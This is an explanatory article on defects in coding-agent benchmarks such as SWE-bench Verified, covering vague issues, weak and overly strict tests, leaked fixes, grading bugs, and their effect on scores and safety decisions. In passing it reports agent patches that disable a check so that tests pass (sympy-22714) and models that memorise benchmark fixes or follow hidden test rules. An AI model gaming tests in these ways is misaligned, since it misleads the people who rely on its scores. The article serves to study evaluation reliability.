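Wang and colleagues also built a detector called PAIChecker. One AI agent compares the issue with its discussion, another compares the issue with the scope of the PR, and a third searches GitHub for related PRs. A coordinator then checks their findings against the evidence they cite, and a final agent reads the code and removes findings the code doesn't support. With the best model for each dataset, the detector agreed with human labels on whether a task had a mismatch in 92.1% of cases on SWE-Gym, a large set of tasks for training agents, and 91.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages.

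The researchers also ran the detector on 200 open PRs in live projects. It flagged 78, and they posted its findings as comments. Developers replied to 17 of these and confirmed 16. That is encouraging, but the other 61 comments got no reply, and developers may be more likely to answer a correct comment.

In the human labels, mismatches are much more common outside Verified, affecting 44.3% of the 2,438 tasks in SWE-Gym and 24.3% of the 300 in Multilingual. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the human screening used to create Verified. The breakdown is consistent with that explanation, since incomplete specifications fall from 14.0% in SWE-Gym to 3.6% in Verified, while defective PRs, which annotators would struggle to spot from the task alone, stay at about 6% in both.

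### Why 13.6% is probably too low

Other audits of Verified found more defects. OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered only 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Wang, Xu and He found 68 in the whole benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 117 tasks, or 23% of the benchmark, for overly strict tests alone. The audits define defects differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Two rules in *PAIChecker* lead it to miss many tasks that the other audits would count.

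Under the first rule, Wang and colleagues call an issue incomplete only if a maintainer explicitly asked for a missing component, such as code that reproduces the bug. They reason that if a maintainer can't work out what the reporter wants, a language model would likely struggle too. The rule is more objective than an annotator's impression of vagueness. But the text may be insufficient even when no maintainer asks for more, because maintainers can often fill in gaps from their own knowledge of the project, and they settle many details themselves. For example, a maintainer wouldn't ask the pylint user to name the function that reads type hints, or ask the scikit-learn user to draft the warning.

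The study also rarely counts differences in exact wording or names as mismatches. It finds only one unspecified literal in Verified, whereas Aggarwal and Hu's judges scored 78 tasks as having tests that require one visible choice among several valid ones, such as a particular message, order or value. Wang and colleagues accept dask-6862, a SWE-Gym task, despite a different function name, because the requested meaning stays the same. That is reasonable for judging whether the developers did what the issue asked, but an agent's patch has to work with the tests, so the name can determine whether it passes.

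In SWE-Gym, by contrast, unspecified literals affect 15.9% of tasks. Human screening probably removed many such tasks from Verified, but the labeling also differed. Two annotators independently labeled every SWE-Gym task using structured questions, whereas the categories were still being developed during the work on Verified. The study's count of unspecified literals leaves out the `"0-0-0"` that django-16667 requires, although it seems to fit the definition.

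## How can a patch pass without a real fix?

Tests can also be too lenient, a problem researchers in automatic program repair ran into years before SWE-bench existed. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches earlier work had reported for three repair tools. The tools were supposed to accept only plausible patches, meaning patches that pass all the tests. Because of errors in the evaluation setup, most of the reported patches weren't even plausible, and the overwhelming majority were not correct. Most of them in effect just deleted part of the program. Deleting the code that crashes is an easy way to stop a crash, and the patch passes if no test checks what else that code did.

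The same year, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues criticized earlier studies for using the same tests both to find a patch and to judge it. This kind of evaluation can't tell a correct patch from one that *overfits* the tests, meaning it works on the tested inputs but fails on others.

Short coding exercises have had weak tests too. In 2023, Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which adds tests to HumanEval and MBPP, two popular sets of small Python problems. EvalPlus has up to 80 times as many tests as the originals, according to *SWE-ABS*, and the added tests caught wrong programs that had passed the original ones.

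Martinez and Franch call any incorrect patch that passes the tests "overfitting". The word is slightly odd for SWE-bench, because an agent can't tune its patch to tests it never sees. But an agent can still overfit to the example in the issue text, and developers often test that same example. Martinez and Franch observe that software-engineering researchers who submit to the leaderboards typically separate correct patches from overfitting ones, whereas papers written for an AI audience report only whether the tests passed.

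### Code that no test runs

A task's evaluation tests always detect some part of what the reference fix does, but that part may be small. If the developers changed two branches of a function and their test runs only one, an agent can leave the other branch broken and still pass. *SWE-ABS* calls this a coverage gap. Such gaps are fairly easy to find because standard tools record which lines run during a test.

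A patch can also pass while breaking another feature, because the grading program doesn't run tests in files that the PR didn't touch.

### A check that the patch switches off

A bad patch can pass a test that runs the right code but doesn't check what the code does. SymPy's `Point2D` class represents a point in the plane and rejects coordinates with an imaginary part. In sympy-22714, a user had turned off SymPy's automatic evaluation, which normally simplifies expressions as soon as it can. `Point2D` then rejected even the ordinary point (1, 2), with an error that imaginary coordinates are not permitted.

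The bug is in how `Point2D` checks its coordinates. It calls `im(a)` to get the imaginary part of each one and raises an error if Python treats any result as true. Normally `im(1)` gives 0, which Python treats as false. With evaluation off, SymPy leaves `im(1)` as an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true.

The developers changed the condition to `im(a).is_zero is False`, which works whether or not SymPy has finished the calculation. The CodeStory agent put the whole check under `if evaluate:`, so it doesn't run when evaluation is off. Both patches accept the point (1, 2) again. But CodeStory's patch also accepts `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the imaginary unit. The developers' patch correctly raises an error for this input. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* found this difference with PatchDiff, a tool that generates tests on which two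 patches behave differently.

The PR's own test only builds the point (1, 2) with evaluation off. It has no assertion, so it passes as long as the code doesn't crash, whether the patch repaired the check or just disabled it.

Turning evaluation off may be a request for less computation, but that is a weak defense of CodeStory's patch. The user complained that the check gave a wrong answer and never asked for it to be skipped. The developers' fix shows that the check can give the right answer with evaluation off.

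### Tests that try only the expected input

A sensible general fix can miss some inputs and still pass because the tests don't include them. This is more common than a crude patch that handles only the one string in SymPy's `kernS` test, which few agents would write.

In django-10973, the issue asks Django to change how it hands a password to PostgreSQL's command-line client. The new version should start the client with Python's `subprocess.run` and pass the password in an environment variable, `PGPASSWORD`. Environment variables have to be strings, so the developers convert the password first:

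`subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)`

The top-ranked agent among the 30 that *SWE-ABS* examined, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, left the conversion out:

`env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd`

If the password is `'secret'`, as in the original test, the two lines do the same thing. If a site's settings file sets the password to the number 12345, the developers' version works but the agent's version fails with an error. In all, 25 patches omit the conversion and pass the original tests but fail a new test with a non-string password.

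A coverage report wouldn't have exposed this weakness, because the line that sets the password runs during the original test. To expose it, someone has to think of an input that makes the two versions behave differently.

*SWE-ABS* counts all 25 patches as wrong, which is debatable. Its summary of the issue doesn't mention passwords that aren't strings, and the code Django was replacing would also have crashed on a number, because it called a string method on the password. The 25 patches leave that old limitation in place, so a test that rejects them arguably checks behavior nobody requested. The example shows how an incomplete test can miss a difference, but also how strengthening a test can make it unfair.

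### Old tests with new arguments

Sometimes the tests don't check the requested change at all. NodeBB, a program for running online forums, is one of the projects in SWE-Bench Pro. The task NodeBB-a91721 asks for a way to register with only an invitation token and no email address. Both of the relevant tests still supply an email address when they register a user, so an agent could leave the email address compulsory and still pass them.

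The developers changed the arguments of some functions, so they updated the existing tests to match. They didn't add a test for registering without an email address.

The edited tests can still qualify as evaluation tests. They fail on the old code because it doesn't accept the new arguments, and they pass on the new code because it does. A real test of registration without an email address would show the same pattern, so the construction scripts can't distinguish the two. The rule that a PR must change a test file doesn't exclude the edited tests either, because updating a function call counts as a change.

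Such a test can be unfair as well as weak. Unless the prompt specified the arguments, an agent could solve the user's problem by allowing registration without an email address and still fail because it arranged the arguments differently.

### The 251 patches in SWE-Bench+

In October 2024, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues published *SWE-Bench+*, the first large manual inspection of patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. They examined patches from SWE-Agent running on GPT-4, then the highest-scoring open-source entry on the leaderboard. The published results listed 286 tasks as solved, and the researchers confirmed from the logs that every test had passed for 251 of them.

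Three developers independently compared each of the 251 patches with the reference fix, read the issue and settled their disagreements in discussion. They called a patch suspicious either because the issue or its comments had given away the solution, or because the patch seemed wrong and weak tests had let it through. Aleithan's master's thesis (2025) revised the counts for the same patches:

| | Paper, October 2024 | Thesis, March 2025 |
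|---|---|---|
| Solution in the issue or comments | 82 patches (32.67%) | 84 patches (33.47%) |
| Suspicious because of weak tests | 78 patches (31.08%) | 62 patches (24.70%) |
| Patches left | 91 | 105 |
| Original resolve rate | 12.47% | 12.47% |
| Resolve rate after filtering | 3.97% | 4.58% |

The paper also gives the filtered rate as 5.49% in one place, but its counts work out to 3.97% (91 of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks).

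Weak tests account for only about 3.4 of the 8.5 percentage points in the fall from 12.47% to 3.97%. Leaked solutions account for about 3.6, and the remaining 1.5 arise because the starting figure counts all 286 listed tasks, although the reviewers inspected only 251 patches. Removing only the patches that the reviewers judged to have passed because of weak tests lowers the resolve rate based on the 251 patches from 10.9% to 7.5%, or to 8.2% with the thesis's counts.

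The reviewers divided the 31.08% into three groups: incorrect fixes, incomplete fixes, and patches that changed different files or functions from the reference fix. Other work sometimes quotes only the figure for the first group, 12.75% of the patches. In the thesis, the three groups contain 19, 33 and 10 patches respectively.

Even the revised figures are probably too high, because some of the thesis's example patches look correct. One lets code iterate backwards through Django's `OrderedSet`, a collection that remembers the order of its items. `OrderedSet` stores its items as dictionary keys. The developers reversed the dictionary, and the agent reversed the dictionary's keys. Reversing a Python dictionary produces its keys in reverse order, so the two patches do the same thing, although Aleithan writes that the results are entirely different.

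The thesis's example of an incomplete fix concerns a Django safeguard against running certain code inside an event loop, the part of a program that schedules asynchronous work. The developers added a setting that turns the safeguard off. According to the thesis, the agent's patch lacks the code that detects a running loop and handles the error when there is none. But that code was already in Django, and it appears as new in the developers' patch only because they indented it under an extra condition.

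The third example is a patch for Matplotlib, a plotting library. The patch changes a file of shared helper functions, while the reference fix changes the plotting code. A patch that changes a different place than the reference fix deserves a closer look, but it isn't necessarily wrong, since some bugs, like the one in django-13794, can be fixed in more than one place.

Reviewers can easily make these mistakes when they compare two pieces of code by eye. In the PatchDiff study, judging the `Point2D` patches required looking up how SymPy defines `im` and `is_zero`, and a test that made the two patches behave differently then settled the question. The SWE-Bench+ figures come from an agent that solved about one task in eight, and patches from today's much stronger agents may be wrong at a different rate.

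### When the issue text gives away the fix

A leaked solution is a different fault from a weak test, which lets broken code pass. If an agent copies a correct fix from the issue, the code works and the task is correctly marked as solved. The score is misleading only if readers take it to mean that the agent found the fix itself. Adding tests can repair a weak test, but a copied fix will pass the new tests too, so the benchmark's builders have to edit the issue text or drop the task.

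Aleithan's thesis divides the 84 leaks into 57 direct solutions and 27 hints. In SymPy issue 16669, the reporter included the exact code that fixes the problem. In a Django issue about password resets, the reporter explained in a sentence that the fix was to add the user's email address to the value Django uses to create the reset token. An agent still has to write that line, but doesn't have to work out what it should do.

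Bug reporters often suggest fixes, and a good developer would use them. The suggestions aren't always right, as the reporter's proposal in django-12308 shows, so an agent sometimes has to judge whether to follow them. A benchmark meant to resemble everyday work could reasonably keep issues that include suggested fixes, but one meant to measure how well a model diagnoses bugs would do better without them.

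The study also counts solutions that appear only in the comments below the issue, on the mistaken assumption that the agent receives those comments. Jimenez and colleagues left the comments out of their experiments. Aider (2024), a project that makes an AI coding assistant, reported that the official leaderboard for SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, accepted only results obtained without the comments. An agent that followed this rule never saw those solutions, so the 33.47% overstates how often the agent was given the answer.

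An agent that sees the answer may not need it. Aleithan took 64 issues with leaks, all of which AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o had solved, then deleted the leaked material by hand and ran the agent again. It still solved 39 of them (61%).

Not all of the other 25 failures show that the agent had relied on a leak. Agents' results vary from run to run, and the thesis doesn't report a second run with the text intact. The deleted hints also included descriptions of the expected behavior, which belong in a bug report, so deleting them may have left some issues underspecified.

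The 3.97% and 4.58% figures exclude the leaked tasks from the number solved but keep them in the total of 2,294, which counts them all as failures. The AutoCodeRover result suggests that an agent could solve many of them without the leak. A fairer calculation would remove every task with a leak from both numbers, including those SWE-Agent failed.

A model can also know a fix from its training data, as GPT-5.2 did with Django's `edit_only` parameter, and editing the issue text won't prevent that. Aleithan therefore collected GitHub issues from after October 2023, the training cutoff of the models in the study, and used a language model to filter out those with leaked solutions. The filter was 86% accurate in tests on SWE-bench. Every agent did worse on the new issues, and the best, AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o, solved 3.83% of them. Memorization may explain some of the drop, but the new issues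 may also have been harder.

Leaks are at least as common in SWE-bench Verified as in the original benchmark. Of the 112 Verified tasks that SWE-Agent with GPT-4 solved, the reviewers found a leak in 38%, compared with 33% for the full set. OpenAI's annotators were looking for vague issues and unfair tests, so they had no reason to flag an issue for spelling out its own fix.

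## How do these defects distort pass rates and rankings?

Flawed tests can make a weak agent look better than it is and a strong one look worse. Suppose an agent submits one patch for each task. Let p be the share of its patches that are correct, a the chance that the tests reject a correct patch, and b the chance that they accept a wrong one. Correct patches that pass make up p(1 − a) of the total, and wrong patches that pass make up (1 − p)b. The reported resolve rate R is the sum of the two:

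R = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, the tests reject 10% of correct patches (a = 0.10) and accept 20% of wrong ones (b = 0.20). A strong agent solves 80 tasks correctly. The tests reject 8 of its correct patches and accept 4 of its 20 wrong ones, so it scores 76%. A weak agent solves 30 tasks correctly. The tests reject 3 of its correct patches and accept 14 of its 70 wrong ones, so it scores 41%. The test errors lower the strong agent's score by 4 points, raise the weak agent's by 11, and shrink the gap between them from 50 points to 35.

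The errors cancel when pa = (1 − p)b, or p = b/(a + b), which is about 0.67 here. The benchmark overstates an agent's ability below that point and understates it above.

| Patches that are correct (p) | Reported rate (R) | Share of failures that were correct patches | Share of passes that were wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 5% | 34% |
| 67% | 67% | 20% | 10% |
| 80% | 76% | 33% | 5% |
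| 100% | 90% | 100% | 0% |

If we knew a and b, we could work backwards from the reported rate to the true one:

p = (R − b) / (1 − a − b)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. The result depends heavily on the error rates. With b at 0.20, a reported pass rate of 76% means a true rate of 80% if a is 0.10, but 93% if a is 0.20. The correction also becomes unstable as a + b approaches 1, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

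### Why a and b are hard to know

To measure a and b, experts have to judge which patches are correct without relying on the benchmark's tests. They need to review both patches that failed and patches that passed, but most studies look at only one group. *SWE-Bench+*, for example, reviewed only patches that had passed, so it estimates the share of passes that are wrong, which isn't b. In the table, that share is 34% for one agent and 5% for another, even though b is the same for both.

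The same problem affects audits of failures. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), one AI agent plants a bug and writes a hidden test for it, and another tries to fix the bug. Two of the researchers checked 50 failed fixes by hand and found that the tests had wrongly rejected three of them, or 6% (95% interval 2.1% to 16.2%). To work out what share of correct repairs the tests reject, they would also need to know how many correct repairs passed.

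The number of flawed tasks doesn't measure how much they distort pass rates or rankings, because an agent may happen to satisfy an unfair test, and a flawed task may still reject every wrong patch.

Grading error rates also vary between models. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) checks this using exact copies of developers' fixes, which language models often produce. An exact copy has to pass, so any recorded failure must be a grading error. On Defects4J bugs for which both models had produced copies, the archived results recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures, but only 2.5% of those from RepairLLaMA, a model built for program repair. These errors come from running the tests. Overly strict tests would cause further errors, but this method can't detect them because an exact copy meets even the arbitrary requirements.

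The value of b probably varies between agents too. An empty patch never passes, because the evaluation tests fail on the original code, but a patch that handles everything except one rare input often will. Strong agents probably write more of these near misses, so their wrong patches may well pass more often than a weak agent's.

### Why defects matter most near the top

Impossible tasks account for a larger share of an agent's failures as the agent improves. Suppose a benchmark has 450 sound tasks and 50 whose tests nobody could satisfy from the issue text. An agent that solves 40% of the sound tasks fails 270 of them plus the 50 impossible ones, so defects account for about 16% of its failures. An agent that solves 90% of the sound tasks fails only 45 of them, so defects account for more than half of its failures, and it cannot score above 90% on the whole benchmark however much it improves.

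This is why OpenAI looked for defects among the tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve. It is also consistent with the *PAIChecker* finding that mismatches are most common among tasks no agent has solved.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It describes a revision of SWE-Bench Pro in which engineers corrected many of the instructions. Of 27 instruction repairs, 18 were to tasks that every earlier setup had failed, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. In one task, agents must list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents reported the folder name, `Sample.app`, but the hidden test required `Sample`. After engineers added an instruction to drop the ending, all five systems tested solved the task. Newer models may account for some of the wider gain, but the missing instruction seems to have been the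 obstacle in this task.

Some defects stay hidden until agents are good enough to reach them. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45 tasks in which agents reproduce the results of research papers from their code. After the best agents had reached near-perfect scores, the researchers read those agents' logs and found 15 tasks with errors, such as wrong reference answers. Weaker agents had usually failed before those errors could affect their results.

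However, not every task that the best agents fail is broken. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, compared published results on SWE-bench Verified and found 51 tasks that none of the top ten agents solved. Human annotators had rated only 14% of these as taking under 15 minutes, compared with 49% of the 285 tasks that all ten solved. The shared failures include many hard problems, but these may also have defects, because a larger change leaves more room for a test to check for something the issue never mentions.

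### When rankings survive

If a and b are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, a higher p always gives a higher R, so flawed tests don't change the expected order. But they multiply the gaps between agents by 1 − a − b. With the invented rates, a true lead of two points becomes 1.4 points, which chance can more easily reverse.

Agents' rankings can change when the tests' error rates differ between agents. Suppose one agent solves 80% of the tasks correctly, but the tests reject 10% of its correct solutions (a = 0.10). A rival solves only 78%, but the tests reject just 6% of its correct solutions (a = 0.06) because its habits happen to match the developers'. If the tests accept 20% of each agent's incorrect solutions (b = 0.20), the better agent scores 76.0% and its rival 77.7%.

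A test that no agent can pass lowers every agent's score equally and doesn't change their ranking. In the results that Liu and colleagues studied, the top ten agents had different outcomes on only 164 of the 500 tasks. All ten failed another 51 tasks, so defects in those tasks can't affect the current ranking of these agents. Repairing the tasks might change it if some of the agents, but not all, had written correct patches.

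Two large experiments on Verified had different results. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent to look for defects in the tasks and in records of agents' attempts. When they removed every task with a flagged problem, the scores of the resulting top 15 rose by 10.7 to 13.2 points. The top three kept their places, though one agent further down rose eight places and another fell eight. When they removed only the tasks with major problems, none of the top 15 moved more than four places.

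*SWE-ABS* kept all the tasks and added tests, which affected agents less evenly. The original top five lost between 12.0 and 16.6 points. The leader lost the most and fell to fifth, while the runner-up lost the least and took first place. Only 2.4 points had separated first place from fifth, so losses that differed by a few points were enough to reorder them. Across all 30 agents, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, where 1 would mean no change.

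The leader's fall isn't clear proof that its code was worse. Some of the new tests may be unfair, like the one with the numeric password in django-10973, and they can also wrongly reject some systems' code more often than others'.

Counting how many agents change places can make the disruption look larger than it is. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and corrected the program that reads test results, which changed 24.4% of the rankings on Verified and 40.9% on SWE-bench Lite. *SWE-ABS* applied UTBoost's tests to its own 30 agents, many of which were nearly tied, and 24 changed places even though scores fell by an average of only 0.7 points and the rank correlation was 0.98.

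The ranking of agents with nearly equal scores was doubtful even before anyone changed the tests. Liu and colleagues compared neighboring agents in the top 30 on Verified, using a statistical test that considers only the tasks on which one agent succeeds and the other fails. A typical pair had different results on 61 tasks, but their totals differed by one. None of the 29 differences was statistically significant, compared with 14 of 23 on the original SWE-bench, which has more tasks and a much wider spread of scores. A one-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better, though a 20-point lead is likely to hold despite many grading errors.

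A researcher can sometimes confirm a winner without knowing a or b. Nafis's method takes the patches that nobody has reliably judged, tries every combination of correct and incorrect, and finds the smallest and largest possible lead. If the same side leads in every case, the missing judgments can't change the winner. A program that chooses among candidate patches was compared with simpler methods 16 times, and the existing records were enough to settle 12 of those comparisons. Under the common convention of counting every unjudged patch as wrong, the program would have won all 16.

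More testing won't always settle the rest, because tests can only rule patches out. Nafis proves that no number of additional tests can separate two agents that would tie if every unjudged patch were counted as wrong. Separating them requires establishing that at least one of those patches is correct.

### When a strict test rewards memory

Memorization is a likely reason for *a* to differ between agents. On a fair test, a model that remembers the developers' fix and one that works out its own can both pass. If the test requires an arbitrary name or message, the model that remembers the fix has a large advantage. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such tasks as testing a model's ability "to read maintainers' minds (or to have memorized them)".

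OpenAI first noticed signs of this in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, including django-14725, where it recalled the `edit_only` parameter. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on Verified, while only 8.8 points separate the first and thirtieth agents in Liu and colleagues' data. Memory may not explain all 31, since the model could have guessed some requirements and the auditors could have judged some tasks too harshly.

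To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task in Verified. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the exact code change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Every model recalled at least some issues or fixes. These results show that the models had been trained on the material, but not how often they use it when solving tasks normally.

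*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1's output contained hidden test rules presented as part of its instructions. This never happened with its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the auditors edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 kept following the old rule. A user would regard this as a mistake, but following the same rule on the original benchmark earns credit. In a smaller replication, apparent hidden rules appeared in K3.1 Pro's output on nine of 63 tasks and in K3's on one.

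Some developers screen for memorization. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic checks SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorization and excludes flagged tasks from its headline numbers. For its own check, *SWE Atlas* compared agents' patches with the reference fixes. This comparison can expose a copied patch, but it will probably miss a model that recalls one parameter name and writes everything else itself, especially since every passing patch must contain that name.

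The highest scores are therefore hard to interpret. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on Verified, according to *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. It failed about 30 tasks, but OpenAI had found serious flaws in about 82, so the model must have passed at least 50 of those. *Overview* also reports that the SWE-bench results held up after aggressive filtering for memorized answers. Some of the score may still reflect small recalled details that the filter missed. If not, either the model was remarkably good at inferring what the developers wanted, or many of the flagged tasks were fairer than OpenAI thought.

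### Scores in safety decisions

OpenAI uses coding evaluations to help decide whether and how to release a model. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing severe risks from its models, includes tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering. In its July 2026 post, OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and affect research priorities.

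False rejections are the more worrying error here, because they make a capable model look less capable. If a company required extra safeguards once an agent could solve 80% of a set of tasks, an agent that really solved 85% would score 79.5% under the invented error rates and avoid the safeguards. False acceptances and memorized answers inflate scores, which could lead a company to restrict a model unnecessarily or to trust it with work it can't do reliably.

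Forecasts can go wrong in the same way. The best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's February 2026 audit. Someone who trusted the tests could have concluded that coding ability was leveling off, but part of the slowdown may have come from tests that reject correct solutions. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, even though OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. A rise that large surely reflects real progress, but a safety team can't determine from the scores alone how much of it came from better engineering and how much from memorized fixes or weak tests.

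## How many accepted patches are wrong?

Several research groups have re-examined patches that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The share they rejected ranges from 1% to about half, mostly because the groups applied different standards. Some ran more of each project's own tests, and others had language models write new ones. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers decide whether they would accept the patches into their projects.

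| Study | Accepted patches | New check | Share that failed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* | 877 from three agents | All of the project's own tests | 7.8% |
| Same study | The same 877 | Generated tests, plus manual inspection of a sample | About 11% (estimate) |
| *UTBoost*, rerun by *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 from 30 agents | New tests from GPT-4o | 1.0% |
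| *SWE-ABS* | The same 11,041 | New tests from GPT-5, which saw the reference fix | 19.8% |
| *TestJack* | 805 from one model | New tests for each patch, drawn from the issue text | 7.6% |
| METR | 265 from five models | Maintainers' decision to merge | About half |

The last column gives percentages of accepted patches rather than all tasks, so the effect on an agent's score is smaller. If an agent passes 60% of the tasks and 10% of those passes are wrong, its resolve rate falls by 6 points.

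### Running the rest of the project's tests

The simplest way to check an accepted patch is to run the project's test files that SWE-bench leaves out. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* applied this check to patches from three agents credited with solving between 53.0% and 62.2% of SWE-bench Verified.

The researchers ran every test file in the repository, once with the agent's patch and once with the reference fix. They counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the reference fix passed. They reran such tests 20 times with the reference fix to exclude any that fail at random. They also ignored tests of coding conventions, such as checks for stray spaces at the end of a line.

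Of the 877 accepted patches, 68 (7.8%) failed, which lowered the agents' resolve rates by 4.5 points on average. One of the 68 was CodeStory's patch for django-13279, which had to write session data (the information a website keeps about a visitor between pages) in an older format. It passed the official tests but failed a test in another file, apparently because Django's existing function for reading the older format couldn't read the patch's output.

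This is probably the most reliable of the estimates. The extra tests were already in the repository when the agent started work, so it could have run them itself. They also mostly check behavior the project had before the fix, so they are less likely to require an arbitrary detail of the reference fix.

### Why different behavior is not yet an error

A project's own tests find only the bugs that someone has thought to test for. To look for others, the same study used PatchDiff, the tool that exposed the disabled check in SymPy's `Point2D`. It works in three steps:

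1. Run the developers' tests and record which functions lead to the changed code. Choose up to ten of these functions that the tests call directly.
2. Show GPT-4o mini both patches and the surrounding code. For each function, ask it ten times for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
3. Run each resulting test 20 times with each patch, and discard any whose outcome seems to depend on chance.

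PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). If all 260 were wrong, the three agents' resolve rates would fall by 17.3 percentage points on average. But some of them may be correct, because a correct patch can behave differently from the reference fix wherever the issue doesn't specify the behavior.

The researchers therefore inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 (28.6%) certainly wrong and four certainly correct, and could not decide about the other 51. For two of the four correct patches, the generated test used input for which the program has no defined behavior. For the other two, the difference came from changes in the reference fix that were unrelated to the issue.

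The task matplotlib-25311 shows why so many cases were undecidable. A user could not save a Matplotlib figure with pickle, Python's tool for storing objects, because pickle can't store the canvas that draws the figure on the screen. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas out when saving and sets it to None when loading, a common way to handle such problems. The developers' patch looks up the canvas whenever other code accesses it, so it remains available after loading. Both patches let the user save the figure, and the issue doesn't specify whether the canvas should be available after loading.

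Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 fixed the reported problem but broke something else, and six fixed only part of it. Three made a harmful change that the fix didn't need, and two contained plain coding mistakes. For example, a patch for sympy-20801 tries to catch a type of error that the code never defines. It passed because no test ran that line.

Applying the 28.6% to all 260 patches gives about 74 wrong ones. Another 23 failed the project's own tests, though PatchDiff found no difference in them. Together these are about 11% of the 877, which means the agents' scores were 6.4 points too high on average (the paper's abstract gives 6.2).

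The 11% counts every undecided patch as correct. If all 51 were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. More inspection might not narrow that range, because the researchers lacked a clear statement of what the user wanted. Even though people had screened the benchmark for vague issues, the issue text was not clear enough to decide two thirds of the cases the researchers inspected.

### Mistakes in reading the test results

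*UTBoost* also compares each patch with the reference fix, but it generates its tests without using either. GPT-4o reads the issue text and the developers' tests, picks a place in the code for new tests, and writes up to 61 versions of them. When an agent's patch and the reference fix get different results on these tests, two of the researchers decide whether the original tests were too weak.

In one task from seaborn, a library for statistical charts, a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values had to handle missing data. The original test had values missing from both x and y. A patch from IBM's agent removes the missing values from each list separately, then raises an error if the lists have different lengths. It passes the original test but fails when only x is missing a value. If x is missing a value in one row and y in another, the lists still match in length, so the patch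 raises no error but pairs some x values with the wrong y values.

The new tests exposed 26 Verified tasks with weak tests. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks, 92 failed (15.7%).

The researchers also found errors in the grading program. It identifies which tests passed by searching the log for certain patterns, which sometimes match the wrong text. In django-13710, the log shows a test's name on one line and a short description on the next, followed by "ok". The program recorded the description, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name.

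Correcting the program changed the lists of tests for 271 of the 500 tasks. Most of those errors were probably harmless, since the program can misread a name the same way every time. But the correction showed that 79 accepted patches were wrong. Together, the new tests and the corrected program exposed 169 distinct wrong patches on Verified, and the bug had hidden nearly as many of them as the weak tests that UTBoost found.

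The corrections removed the gap at the top of the leaderboard. Amazon Q Developer had led devlo by 55.0% to 54.2%, and both fell to 53.6%.

### Inventing wrong patches to improve the tests

*SWE-ABS* searches for weak tests much more aggressively. For each task, GPT-5 strengthens the tests in several steps:

1. It reads the issue text, the reference fix and the developers' tests, then writes new tests for unusual cases.
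2. It reviews these tests and loosens any that depend too closely on the reference fix, such as those that require an exact error message.
3. A separate program traces which nearby lines affect the changed code or depend on it. GPT-5 then writes tests for any of those lines that the tests don't yet run.
4. GPT-5 invents up to two wrong patches that still pass the developers' tests.
5. Three model judgments decide by majority vote whether each invented patch concerns the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the reference fix.
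6. If a wrong patch also passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes another test to catch it. If a patch that is equivalent to the reference fix fails, GPT-5 loosens the tests responsible.

The invented patches reveal mistakes that the tests miss even in code the tests run. In astropy-14365, the code has to read a case-insensitive data format in which "NO" marks a missing value. GPT-5 invented a patch that recognizes "NO" and "no" but not "No". The developers' tests use only the first two spellings, so the incomplete patch passes.

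Of the 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 top agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the strengthened tests. At least one patch failed in 251 of the 500 tasks. The average resolve rate fell by 14.56 percentage points. The original leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the highest score on the strengthened tests was 65.4%. Strong agents mostly stayed near the top, and the rank correlation between the original and new rankings was 0.82.

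Most of the drop came from the first tests GPT-5 wrote, which lowered the average score by 10.34 points on their own. Adding tests for lines that no test had run increased the drop to 11.30 points, and the invented patches increased it to 14.56.

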